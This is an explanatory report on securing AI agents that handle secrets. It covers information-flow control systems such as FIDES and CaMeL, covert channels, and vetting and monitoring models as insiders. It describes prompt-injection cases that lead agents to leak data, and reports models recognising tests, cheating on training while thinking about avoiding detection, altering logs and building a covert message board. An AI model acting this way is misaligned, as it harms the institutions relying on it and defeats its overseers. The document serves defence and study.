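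The latest US document is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for advanced AI. The ten voluntary practices are mainly for companies that train and test highly capable agents, but the agencies write that institutions using such agents may also apply them. They recommend limiting each agent to the data, systems and tools its task requires, and telling it clearly where the task ends. They also recommend using disposable systems where possible and restricting communication between agents, two measures that might have prevented OpenAI's agents from building their message board.

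US federal agencies advise companies to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", a large change from treating a break-out as a freak event. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called the agencies' document the US government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on test environments for AI models. The document covers actions that nobody instructed the agent to take, so an institution needs other guidance to deal with prompt injection.

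The agencies broadly agree, but several helped write more than one of these documents, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Their advice mostly extends established security principles to agents, and they give no figures for how much each measure reduces leaks. Restricting egress has the strongest experimental support, having stopped every attempted theft in the small test by Lan and colleagues.

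### Does narrow access defeat the purpose?

People want an assistant that searches everything because they often don't know what they are missing. The logistics agent may report that a September shipment was late but never find the memo explaining why, which is filed among the general policies. In intelligence work, the missing document could contain a warning. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, official investigators criticised US agencies for failing to share what they knew. An agent that sees only what somebody already thought relevant may repeat that failure.

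Much of this loss comes from the limit on the task, which an institution can relax without changing the other limits. If the agent finds no explanation in the 190 documents, it can ask to search the policies as well, and the officer can agree in a few seconds. The agent still can't open the western records, but neither can the officer. Relaxing the limit on request works less well when the agent doesn't detect that anything is missing.

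A second answer is to separate broad reading from the ability to send. One agent could search everything its user is allowed to see, on a system that cannot send data out, while another handles email and reads only what the user gives it. This is less convenient, because somebody has to move material between the two agents. An attacker who planted instructions would find it much harder to get data out, although the user could still pass on something sensitive by mistake.

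*Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a more flexible approach that Microsoft is trying, in which Guardian Agents monitor other agents and restrict their access after risky behaviour. This could allow broader access at the start, but the Guardian Agents have to detect the problem before the data leaves, and an agent can disclose a password in its first message. The approach is better suited to long tasks, where stopping an agent early prevents most of the harm.

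The six agencies recommend starting with little access and expanding it as an organisation learns how the agent behaves. They would prioritise containment and the ability to reverse mistakes over efficiency until security methods and standards mature. That is a reasonable default for an office that wants faster summaries, because the office loses little by waiting.

The objection is strongest for analysts whose job is to find connections across compartments. A narrow agent can't do that job, and opening the compartments to every user would remove the protection they provide. An institution could instead admit a small team to all the relevant compartments and let an agent on an isolated system serve only that team. A team member would have to check which compartments a finding draws on before it is shared with anyone else.

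## Can a system track secrets through a model and block their way out?

An agent can pass every access check and still send what it read to the wrong person. Suppose an officer may read a Secret delivery plan and emails from the haulage company that will carry the goods. The officer's AI assistant may open both, but it must not copy the plan into a reply to the company. Bell–LaPadula would prevent this, but would also block a harmless reply about parking. Information-flow control can be more precise. Software labels each piece of data, carries the labels along as the agent combines the data, and blocks any output whose label forbids the destination.

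### Noninterference

In 1982, the computer scientists Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined a very strict standard for this kind of protection, called noninterference. Imagine running a system twice with the same public inputs but different secrets. The system meets the standard if a person without clearance sees exactly the same thing both times:

if public(x) = public(y), then public(F(x)) = public(F(y))

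F is the system, x and y are two complete sets of inputs, and public( ) keeps only what the uncleared person can see. A language model's output varies by chance, so runs on x and y must give that person the same probability of seeing each result. The standard rules out both copied sentences and subtler clues, such as an email that the agent sends only when the secret has a certain value.

A useful assistant can't fully meet the standard of noninterference, which requires that secrets have no effect on what outsiders can see. If an officer asks the assistant to tell a haulier which day to come, the email has to change when the secret plan changes. Even a login screen breaks the rule, because it responds differently to a right and a wrong password. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, concluded that enforcing noninterference would essentially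 mean barring an agent from any tool with publicly visible effects once it had read a secret. They settled for a weaker standard called explicit secrecy, which stops direct copying of secrets but not inferences from the steps an agent takes.

### How the labels work

Each item carries two labels. The confidentiality label lists who may read it, and the integrity label records whether an outsider could have written it. When software combines two items, only people who may read both may read the result, and the result counts as untrusted if either item does. If Ann, Bob and Cy may read one file and Bob, Cy and Di may read another, only Bob and Cy may read a summary of both.

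It is hard to tell which parts of a model's input shaped its output. The cautious solution is to give everything the model writes the combined label of everything it has read so far, called the context label.

Suppose the officer asks the assistant to compare the haulier's latest email with the delivery plan and report any differences to the colonel. Somebody at the haulage company has planted an instruction in the email to send the plan to an outside address.

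| What the assistant reads | Who may read it | Integrity | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer's request | Anyone | Trusted | Anyone; trusted |
| The Secret delivery plan | Officer, colonel, planner | Trusted | Officer, colonel, planner; trusted |
| The haulier's email | Officer, colonel, haulier | Untrusted | Officer, colonel; untrusted |

The model follows the planted instruction and requests an email to the outside address. Before any tool runs, a fixed program outside the model compares the request with the institution's policy. Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules:

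- Trusted action: the agent may take a consequential action only if nothing untrusted could have influenced it.
- Permitted flow: the agent may send data only to people who may read it.

The email to the outside address breaks both rules, so the program blocks it. Because the program doesn't have to recognise the planted text as an attack, rewording the text doesn't help the attacker.

The genuine report to the colonel satisfies the permitted-flow rule but not the trusted-action rule, because the assistant has read an untrusted email. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) let an agent send a message that satisfies either rule. Under that policy, the colonel gets the report, even though the planted text could have made it false.

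The either-rule policy also lets a user send anything to anyone as long as the agent has read only trusted material, on the assumption that the user means to release it. That may suit a company, but an officer often has no authority to release a Secret plan. A classified network should therefore apply the permitted-flow rule to every message.

### FIDES hides data from the planner

In the example, one outside email stopped the assistant from taking any action that required a trusted context. FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, avoids this by keeping the email away from the model that plans the work. When a tool returns data that would tighten the context label, the software stores the data in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. The model can output a command to forward "email 1" to the colonel without receiving the email's text. The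 software then fills in the text and checks its label.

If the task requires a summary, the planner passes the variable to a second, quarantined model. The summary goes into another variable with the same restrictions as the email. Text planted in the email can still distort the summary, but it can't start an action, because the quarantined model has no tools and the planner never receives that text.

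Sometimes the planner has to learn something before it can continue. If a user wants a meeting added to the calendar whenever an email asks for one, the planner must know whether the email contains such a request. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no. If the answer is yes, the planner has the quarantined model put the date and time in another variable and passes that variable to the calendar. An institution can accept this small influence from an untrusted source because a single yes or no is unlikely to carry an attacker's instruction. The planner may also read the full email, but the context then takes on the email's label.

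Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted instructions. The results below are for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They show the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking, and the number of attacks that succeeded in separate runs:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
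| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The simple averages are 84%, 42% and 50%. Hiding data therefore recovered only a small part of the loss caused by the checks. The benchmark's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES, but the researchers reviewed these by hand and decided that none was real. With the checks switched off, 21 attacks succeeded, so hiding the data was not enough on its own.

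FIDES worked better with a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, completing 16 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent under the same checks. The extra calls to the quarantined model make FIDES slower and use more tokens. Costa and colleagues did not measure by how much, and they had not tried to make it efficient.

### CaMeL writes the plan first

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, which also separates a planning model from a quarantined one. The main difference, according to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), is that CaMeL's planner sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a complete Python program before the agent opens any file. A special interpreter then runs the program and sends outside text to the quarantined model.

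Planted text can't add a step to an existing program, but it might change the data a step uses, such as an address the program looks up in a document. The interpreter therefore records where each value came from and who may read it, and can check these records against a policy before each tool call.

A CaMeL agent follows a program written in advance, so unlike an ordinary agent, it can't try something else when it finds a problem the program doesn't cover. In some of the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a tool returned data for the wrong period and the program continued as if the data were correct.

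Their tests covered teams of agents built on five models, with CaMeL's data policies switched off so only the fixed plan provided protection. On one set of professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, it cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%.

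That average combines very different results for old and new models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, but 1.5% of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. CaMeL therefore gave the strongest models very little measurable protection and made them substantially less useful. But the attacks came from a fixed benchmark, and Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that attackers who adapt to their target have beaten every leading model tested in a large public competition. A fixed plan also limits what a previously unseen attack can do.

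The data policies cause a larger drop in completed tasks. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. It completed 67% to 71% of them without the policies, depending on the model, and 37.5% with them. With the policies on, no attack succeeded in the runs that finished, but some runs did not finish.

### Successors and critics

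A team of CaMeL agents can be insecure even if each agent is secure alone. In one test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, the first agent fetched job applicants' details from a database that contained a planted instruction. A second agent summarised them and asked a third to send the summary to a colleague. The summary still contained the instruction, and the third agent's planner treated it as part of its user's request. The third agent then emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

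The researchers fixed this by making agents pass instructions and data to each other separately, so that a planner never reads data from another agent. After the change, no attack in the benchmark succeeded, but task success fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. Its interpreter labels values that a program changes, but it can miss a value that the program left unchanged because of a secret. CaMeL also retries failed programs outside the part of the system that tracks labels. Whether a program is blocked can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal the secret bit by bit.

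LLMbda, a small programming language designed in response, attaches a label to every value. A computer-checked proof shows that programs in it satisfy a form of noninterference. The proof covers the software that calls the model, but not what an observer could learn from whether a program finishes.

A program can also deliberately treat untrusted data as trusted, which is called endorsement. It needs to do this for tasks like paying a bill described in a file. Endorsement weakens the protection against planted text but not the protection of secrets. The planner must choose what to endorse before it sees any outside data.

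The researchers' own agent, Randori, completed 75% of the banking tasks using GPT-5.2, twice the share that CaMeL completed with its policies on. Randori enforced only some of CaMeL's policies, which may explain part of its lead. Across three models, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had told the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels can't distinguish a forged bill from a real one if the user has already chosen to trust the file.

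Kolluri and colleagues object to how researchers usually measure the drawbacks of these systems. Tests compare a protected agent, which has to obey every rule without help, to an unprotected agent that nobody supervises. In practice, a careful institution would require a person to approve each consequential action by an unprotected agent. Labels can reduce that work, because a person needs to review only the actions that would break a rule.

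Prudentia, a system that builds on FIDES, gives the planner the rules so that it can avoid breaking them. On AgentDojo, it reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES, and it completed up to 9% more tasks without any approvals. If an email requests ten actions, Prudentia can ask the user to endorse the email once instead of approving each action, but one careless endorsement then lets all ten through.

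Most of these results come from AgentDojo, whose tasks suit planning in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that the average plan there contains only 4.9 tool calls. The paper extends CaMeL's design to agents that operate a computer's screen, and it describes their tasks as much harder. An office assistant that works for hours on a vague request would probably lose more usefulness than these figures suggest.

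### Why everything ends up secret

Combining labels can only make them stricter. If R₀ is the set of people who may read the agent's output at the start, and Aᵢ is the set who may read document i, then after n documents the readers are:

Rₙ = R₀ ∩ A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ

Each document can only remove people from this set. *APPA* (2026) includes a proof that an agent's label becomes more restrictive in this way until it stops changing.

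Suppose an officer has 99 colleagues, and each document is open to the officer and a random 80% of those colleagues. After the agent has read ten documents, about 11 colleagues are still allowed to read its output (99 × 0.8¹⁰), and after twenty, about one is. Real access lists overlap more than random ones, so the group of permitted readers usually shrinks more slowly, but a single document from a small compartment can shrink it at once.

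Researchers call this label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measured it in simulated groups of agents and found that the loss of usefulness depends heavily on the number of agents, how they are connected and which tools each one has. Better design reduced the problem but could not eliminate it, because labels could still only become more restrictive.

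An institution can slow label creep by starting a new session for each task, or by hiding data in variables as FIDES does. Costa and colleagues also describe a method that identifies which documents influenced an answer, then generates the answer again from those alone, so the new answer needs only their labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests labels that estimate how much information an output carries about each source. These would be less restrictive, but an estimate can be wrong, so the system could no longer guarantee that it would block a secret.

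### Who decides what to release?

Labels never drop on their own, so an institution that wants to share anything based on a secret needs a procedure for lowering them, called declassification. *Agent libOS* (2026) notes that security researchers sort release rules by what may be released, who may release it, where and when. The officer's institution might allow the release of the delivery date but not the route. It could let the head of logistics release the date, but only through the contracts mailbox and in the 24 hours before the delivery.

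A fixed program can enforce such a rule if it can recognise the date. A free-text summary is harder to check, because somebody has to judge whether the wording reveals anything else. Prudentia has no general command for lowering a confidentiality label, because Kolluri and colleagues think the right decision depends too much on the situation. Instead, a person must approve each message. This is cautious but slow, and that person must have the authority to release the information as well as access to it.

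### When the labels are wrong

The checks depend on accurate labels. Costa and colleagues marked data as untrusted wherever AgentDojo contained an attack, so FIDES had almost perfect information about where planted text could appear. An institution doesn't have that information. If it labels everything on its shared drive as trusted, including a supplier's contract, the checks will treat instructions in the contract as the institution's own.

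Confidentiality labels can be too strict or too loose. Software might infer an email's permitted readers from its address line, although the recipients may have shared it more widely. If somebody retypes a Secret paragraph without its marking, it will look unclassified and every check will let it through. Institutions also tend to overclassify documents, so the checks may block harmless work and encourage staff to bypass them.

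Correct labels on individual records don't prevent leaks through aggregation, because combining two unclassified labels produces another unclassified label. Lahjouji and Colaco consider information-flow control the only mechanism in their survey that covers both leaks from combined data and inferences across a conversation. It covers them only if somebody has written a rule about the combination, which software can then enforce using labels that record each source.

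### Hidden channels

Label checks, like ordinary access controls, can miss covert channels. *AgenticOS* (2026) lists request timing, output length, whether to use a tool, and the choice between equally acceptable wordings.

*AgenticOS* proposes sending requests in batches at fixed times, padding outputs to standard sizes and requiring fixed forms instead of free text. These measures narrow the hidden channels but don't close them. If an institution sent one batch every ten minutes and each batch leaked one bit, a random twelve-character password of about 79 bits would take about 13 hours to leak. That gives security staff time to notice the leak. But the delays and forms make the agent slower and less useful, so they make most sense for agents that handle the most sensitive data.

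Limiting how much information leaves a system may not limit the harm. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that agents able to coordinate could use a very small channel to send the most damaging fact. A single bit can reveal whether an operation will take place tomorrow, so a yes-or-no answer may still give away the whole secret even though it is too short to contain a planted instruction.

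Schroeder de Witt's argument is theoretical and doesn't show that agents in use today send such signals. But OpenAI's agents built a message board out of folder names, which shows that agents can find ways to communicate that their operators did not intend. Keeping an agent that handles secrets apart from any agent with outside access reduces the opportunity for secrets to leak this way.

### Are output filters good enough?

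Many institutions already use data-loss filters, which inspect outgoing messages for classification markings, passwords, identity numbers or passages from known documents. These filters require no changes to the agent and also catch employees' mistakes. But they can miss a reworded secret, as can the automatic checks at a gateway between networks.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, a system that combines tracking with inspection. Ordinary software records which protected files an agent has read and intercepts everything the agent tries to send or share. If the recipient is neither approved nor banned, a separate model compares those files with the outgoing text and answers only "safe" or "blocked". The outsider talking to the agent can't talk to this checker. The checker can recognise a paraphrase because it is given the original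 secret.

In the researchers' tests, which did not include prompt injection, FlowSeal kept leaks to between 0% and 3.3% of sensitive items. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best other defence. But because a model makes the final decision, FlowSeal can't guarantee that a secret won't leak. Shim and colleagues criticise FIDES for leaving enforcement to the model. That criticism seems mistaken, because Costa and colleagues describe a separate program that checks every tool call.

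Filters make sense for a chatbot that shows its answers only to the employee who asked, and for older software that can't carry labels. They can also catch a mislabelled secret if the text contains a recognisable marking or password.

Label tracking is worthwhile when an agent reads protected data and outside text and can also send messages. It works best for repetitive tasks with predictable recipients, such as sending delivery reports, because developers can write the rules in advance. An analyst doing open-ended research would run into label creep much sooner. Label tracking is easier to set up on classified networks because many of their documents already carry markings.

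An institution can use both labels and a model that inspects content, but it should decide which one prevails when they disagree. *Agent libOS* lets the model block a message or refer it to a person, but never approve one that the labels forbid. FlowSeal's checker can approve such a message, which saves staff time. That may be acceptable where a small leak rate is tolerable, as with a company's customer records, but not for a file that names an intelligence source.

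## How can an institution vet and watch a model it has let in?

Even with tight permissions and label checks, an agent must be able to read some secrets and contact some people to be useful. Governments have the same problem with their staff. A cleared analyst can memorise a document and repeat it to a friend, and no access setting will prevent that. US agencies therefore investigate people before giving them access and run insider-threat programmes to monitor how they use it afterwards.

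### The case for treating models as insiders

In June 2026, Pistillo and colleagues argued that these programmes should also cover AI models. They reduce insider risk to two elements: authorised access to something important, such as files, a network or staff, and an action that can damage national security. The insider need not intend harm. US policy has covered damage done "wittingly or unwittingly" since 2012, so it applies to a clerk who emails the wrong attachment as well as to a spy.

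A model on a classified network clearly meets the first element. For the second, the memorandum cites laboratory tests in which models leaked information, sabotaged work or tried to copy their own weights, as well as the ordinary mistakes all models make. It also lists conduct that would make other harm worse, such as secretly gaining access to a restricted tool or disabling a monitor. Because intent doesn't matter under the US definition, an agent that posts a password just to finish its task meets both elements.

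Most US insider-risk rules refer to "a person" or define insiders as personnel, which Pistillo and colleagues call a coverage gap. The gap could cause trouble even where agencies monitor user activity, as they are supposed to on all classified networks. If an agent works under an officer's account, its activity will appear in the records as the officer's, and investigators may ask the officer to explain files that the agent opened.

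The memorandum recommends testing each model in conditions like those of its intended job, with testers trying to provoke misconduct. Agencies would then monitor the model continuously and block harmful actions promptly. They would also add controls strong enough to prevent harm even if a model evaded both the tests and the monitoring. Each programme should define in advance what conduct disqualifies a model from access, and how staff withdraw access and review the case.

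### Counterintelligence for models

Graves (2026) reaches a similar position from the history of espionage in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*. Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow for more than two decades while working in FBI counterintelligence, and the FBI identified him only after obtaining evidence from a Russian source. Aldrich Ames of the CIA passed polygraph tests while living far beyond his visible means. Both understood how their agencies checked staff. Hanssen searched the FBI's case database for signs that he was under suspicion, and although the searches left records, nobody routinely checked them.

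A model that recognises a test may have a similar advantage. Graves points to Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders, which partly translate the numbers inside a model into ordinary sentences. The translations suggested that two Claude models recognised tests more often than they said in their written answers. When Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the translation included thoughts about avoiding detection, which an examiner who read only the answers might have missed.

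Graves proposes that intelligence agencies employ AI counterintelligence officers, who would work for the agency, not the model's supplier. They would review which AI agents opened which datasets, which reports the agents helped write, and whether the agents behaved differently when the stakes were high. They would also re-examine each model periodically, since developers change how they train models and discover new faults. If a model proved unreliable, they would assess the damage to the agency's work as well as any loss of secrets.

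This proposal is narrower than the memorandum's. Graves treats an invented answer as an accuracy problem and a hacked model as a cybersecurity problem. For Graves, counterintelligence begins when a system has trusted access, some discretion and influence over what the institution believes, and its workings are hard to inspect. The memorandum's wider definition is better for preventing leaks because it also covers accidents. But a small specialist team couldn't investigate every mistake, so Graves's threshold makes more sense for defining that team's job.

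### Where the comparison with people fails

Pistillo and colleagues call the insider risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. That is fair as a description of the damage, but it is a poor guide to vetting:

| Check on a cleared person | Nearest check on a model | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Finances and foreign contacts | The supplier's owners, staff and training data | The model has no debts or travel to investigate |
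| Interview and polygraph | Staged scenarios and inspection of internal activity | Testers can repeat a scenario thousands of times, but the model may recognise it |
| Continuous vetting | New tests after each change to the model, its tools or its instructions | A supplier's update can change the model's behaviour overnight |
| Suspension of a clearance | Withdrawal of the agent's credentials | Other copies may have the same fault |

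Investigators caught Ames partly by examining his money, and a model would leave no such trail. But they can pause a model, copy it and question the copies. Graves argues that this raises the standard, because an agency that can inspect a trusted system and chooses not to will struggle to defend that choice later. Inspecting a model's internal activity requires access to its weights, which suppliers may be reluctant to grant. An agency should settle that access in the contract, before it depends on the model.

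A model can also pass thousands of tests and still fail often in daily use. If it behaves well in 3,000 independent trials, its true failure rate is probably below about 1 in 1,000. An institution that runs 100,000 agent tasks a day could still have up to 100 failures a day. This limit holds only if the trials resemble real work and the model can't distinguish between the two.

Copies of a model also fail together, which employees usually don't. If each of 1,000 employees has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being a leaker, there will be one leaker on average, and the chance of more than five is about 0.06%. If the institution instead uses 1,000 copies of a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious hidden flaw, the average number of flawed copies is still one, but either all of them have the flaw or none do. An institution therefore gains little by having one copy approve another's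 work, and it needs a second supplier if it wants to keep operating after suspending a model.

The memorandum concedes that models that misbehave in adversarial laboratory tests may not do so in deployment. The summer's intrusions into real companies made that less reassuring, but they happened during hacking exercises. There appears to be no published misconduct rate for agents doing routine work on classified networks. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that models may be even riskier than people because programmes to manage human insiders already exist, which is possible but a guess without such a rate.

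### Logs, limits and decoys

An ordinary server log might record that an account opened a file at 02:14. To investigate an agent, staff also need to know which user made the request, what the task was, which version of the model ran and where the output went. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises keeping prompts, tool calls and retrieved sources, because without them it can be hard to prove what data an AI system accessed. The agent must not be able to edit these logs, since models in tests have altered records of their own activity. The logs also need protection because they may contain the secrets the agent read.

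A person or an AI system then has to read them. At five minutes per task, reviewing 100,000 tasks a day would take about 1,190 people working seven hours each. According to Johnson, METR president Chris Painter told Congress in October that there is so much data that AI companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during testing.

Suppose 10 of the 100,000 tasks are harmful, and an AI monitor flags nine of them along with 1% of the harmless ones. It will raise about 1,009 alerts, which 12 people could review in a day. This is far more manageable, but fewer than 1% of the alerts will be for harmful tasks, so reviewers may get used to dismissing them. The monitor may also share the agent's flaws. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA cautions against relying on AI monitors alone and recommends that both people and AI systems test the controls before use.

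Limits on how many documents an agent can open need less judgement. Pogorelec (2026), in *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*, describes a Trellix survey in which 600 corporate security chiefs reported an average of 15 hours to detect and respond to insider risk from AI agents. The figure is only a rough guide, because Trellix sells security products and companies may not time their responses accurately. In 15 hours, an agent that opens one document a second could read 54,000 documents. A limit of 200 an hour would reduce that to 3,000. The limit has to cover all of a user's agents together, or the user could get around it by dividing the work among them. It would not stop an agent that finds a password in a single file.

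A decoy can catch that agent. Security staff plant a false document or password that no legitimate task requires, and software raises an alarm when anyone uses it. Decoy documents work less well with agents than with people, because an agent with a search tool may open one innocently, and a false war plan could end up in an analyst's summary. Decoy passwords work better because, although an agent may come across one by accident, trying to log in with it is a much clearer sign of trouble. Staff should still treat the alarm only as a reason to investigate, since the agent may be following planted instructions or trying whatever might get its task done.

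### The ChatGPT uploads at CISA

A case at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, shows the uses and limits of automated alerts. Madhu Gottumukkala, then CISA's acting director, uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT in the summer of 2025, according to Politico's *Trump's acting cyber chief uploaded sensitive files* (2026). The report, published on 27 January, relies on four unnamed officials at the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department. None of the files were classified, but some were marked "for official use only".

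The department blocked ChatGPT for other employees at the time, but Gottumukkala had asked for and received special permission to use it. CISA's sensors flagged the uploads in August, and one official said there were several warnings in the first week alone. Senior officials then reviewed whether the uploads had harmed government security. Politico could not establish what they concluded.

A CISA spokesperson confirmed that Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place" and described the use as short-term and limited. The spokesperson also said Gottumukkala last used it in mid-July. If the alerts came in August, either the sensors took at least two weeks to flag the uploads or the agency's date is wrong. The spokesperson did not confirm what Gottumukkala uploaded.

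Grassley (2026), the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Gottumukkala on 5 February requesting the documents and the review's findings, and asking whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the files. The letter cites Politico, so it doesn't independently confirm the story. The question about removal is the most practical one, because OpenAI would have held a copy outside the government's control, and an alert can start an investigation but can't bring a file back.

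The block on ChatGPT would have prevented the uploads if the agency had not made an exception. A narrower exception could have let Gottumukkala use the website while software stopped him from uploading any file with a government marking. Somebody could have evaded this check by retyping the text, but it would have caught ordinary mistakes. The department's own chatbot, DHSChat, avoids this problem because it keeps queries and documents inside federal networks.

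### Stopping an agent and assessing the damage

When an alert turns out to be real, staff have to stop the agent's program as well as cancel its credentials, because some temporary credentials keep working until they expire. They also have to replace every password the agent has read and check whether it left copies or instructions where another agent could find them. NIST, NSA and CISA advise verifying and strengthening containment before restarting agents, since they may resume what they were doing, as OpenAI's agents did with their message board.

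After a spy's arrest, agencies usually begin a damage assessment by working out what the spy could have seen. Good logs can shorten the assessment for an AI agent, because they show which documents it opened and where it sent its output. If the logs are incomplete, the institution has to assume that an adversary may have everything the agent could access.

Graves's wider assessment, which covers the work the model shaped, is harder. In April, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that within a couple of years the agency would have AI co-workers that help draft key judgments. If one of them had consistently left out a certain kind of report, analysts would have to find every judgment it had influenced and every later report that relied on those judgments. They would need the full search results from which the model chose, as well as logs of the documents it cited, because the fault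 would lie in what it left out.

Because the model is software, the agency can repeat its work. It could give the same search results to a different model and ask analysts to review only the cases where the two summaries differ in substance. This would miss any bias that both models share, and it would work only if the agency had kept the original documents and instructions.

### Have the rules caught up?

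As of early December 2026, the US appears to have published no binding rule that treats an AI model as an insider, though some existing law overlaps with the idea. Section 6602 of the fiscal 2026 defence policy act requires intelligence agencies to track and evaluate the AI they use, including its safety and trustworthiness, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*. An agency could meet that requirement with general performance reviews, without checking how a particular AI agent used its access.

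The October guidance comes closer. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. It also covers near-misses, and recommends severity scores, practice drills and a channel for outsiders to report problems. Such a channel might have helped OpenAI connect the Hugging Face break-in with its own agents sooner. But the guidance is voluntary and leaves out prompt injection. An insider-risk programme would have to cover prompt injection too, because the harm still comes through authorised access.

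Two proposals in Congress would go further. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a provision that would order a review of whether intelligence agencies adequately manage AI agents' access to information. The review would also cover the labelling of intelligence that AI has written or changed, since such labels would make a damage assessment easier. The Director of National Intelligence would also have to issue policy guidance on agents. The committee approved the bill in August, but the full Congress still had to pass it.

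The other is the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in the autumn. According to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), it would apply to companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth $100 million or more. They would have to disclose who can access their models' weights, and any past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without prompting. They would have to report security incidents within 72 hours of discovery. They would have to report worrying conduct by a model within seven days of discovering that the issue was material, so a company that took a month to reach that conclusion could still report on time. The bill would give the Pentagon more information about its suppliers, but the department would still have to monitor the agents on its own networks.

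Companies can act without waiting for Congress. Google published a framework in June that describes AI agents as "potential insider threats" and gives businesses a way to oversee and stop them, according to *New Google Framework Dubs AI Agents as 'Potential Insider Threats'* (Rowe, 2026).

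## Why do some institutions rank this risk above existential risk?

Monitoring AI agents takes money and staff time, so security agencies have to choose which dangers to prioritise. An existential risk from AI is the chance that AI will cause human extinction or permanently end humanity's control over its own future. Either outcome would be far worse than any leak, but agencies' public warnings about AI mostly concern more immediate dangers. *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years* (Regan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an international alliance of intelligence agencies warned that AI models capable of overwhelming the defences of governments and businesses were months away. In a letter that the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published in November, senators urged a White House task force on advanced AI to lead a national effort against AI-enabled cyberattacks.

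Security agencies mostly rank leaks above extinction implicitly, through what they work on. None appears to have published a formal ranking, and the people who state one openly tend to be outside commentators.

### The case for putting leaks first

A security agency has a legal duty to protect particular secrets. Universities and AI companies can study human extinction, but if the team responsible for a network neglects its passwords to do the same, nobody else will replace them.

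Leaks also don't require any advance in technology. The Accenture and ChatGPT cases both involved tools already in everyday use. In their letter, the senators also cited a report from the AI company Cohere that a Chinese-developed Qwen model tried to connect without authorisation to a server in China during a security test. They acknowledged that this didn't establish deliberate malice, but an agency has to block such a connection whatever the reason.

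An agency can count how many files an AI agent opened and how many hours passed before somebody cancelled its password, and it can name the official responsible. Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, stressed this kind of accountability in The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is 'Out of Control' the Goal?* (2026). Siskind argued that people had made every decision behind the OpenAI agents' break-out, including the decisions to lower the safety limits, design the test environment and supply the tool that let the agents reach the internet.

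Siskind also criticised companies that warn of extinction while continuing to accelerate, arguing that talk of uncontrollable technology distracts from their own choices. This is a good reason to hold the companies responsible, but it doesn't show that extinction is unlikely, because a series of avoidable human decisions could also lead to a much larger disaster.

Some leaks are irreversible. A government can replace a leaked password, but it can't make a foreign intelligence service forget an informant's name or a weapon design. Fortune (2026) noted that breaches at an agency such as the CIA could endanger lives.

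Finally, the agency can act on this risk directly. It can close an account within hours, but it may have little influence over how a company trains its next model. Its officials therefore have a sensible reason to focus on the harm they can prevent.

### Who holds this view?

Michael Aaron Cody, an independent writer on physics and defence policy, stated the view most directly in a September 2026 article for Foreign Policy In Focus. Cody described the largest risk of the Pentagon's AI expansion as "data, people, and discipline" and dismissed the idea of a science-fiction AI turning against the United States.

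Cody cites research showing that people often disclose more to a conversational program than to another person or a questionnaire, especially when it feels anonymous and non-judgmental. As staff get used to using the same chatbot every day, they take less care over what they paste into it. Cody doubts that training can solve this. Military enthusiasts have repeatedly posted restricted material on forums for the video game *War Thunder* to win arguments about weapons. Cody adds that allies who share intelligence with the United States have reason to ask whether that intelligence is still safe.

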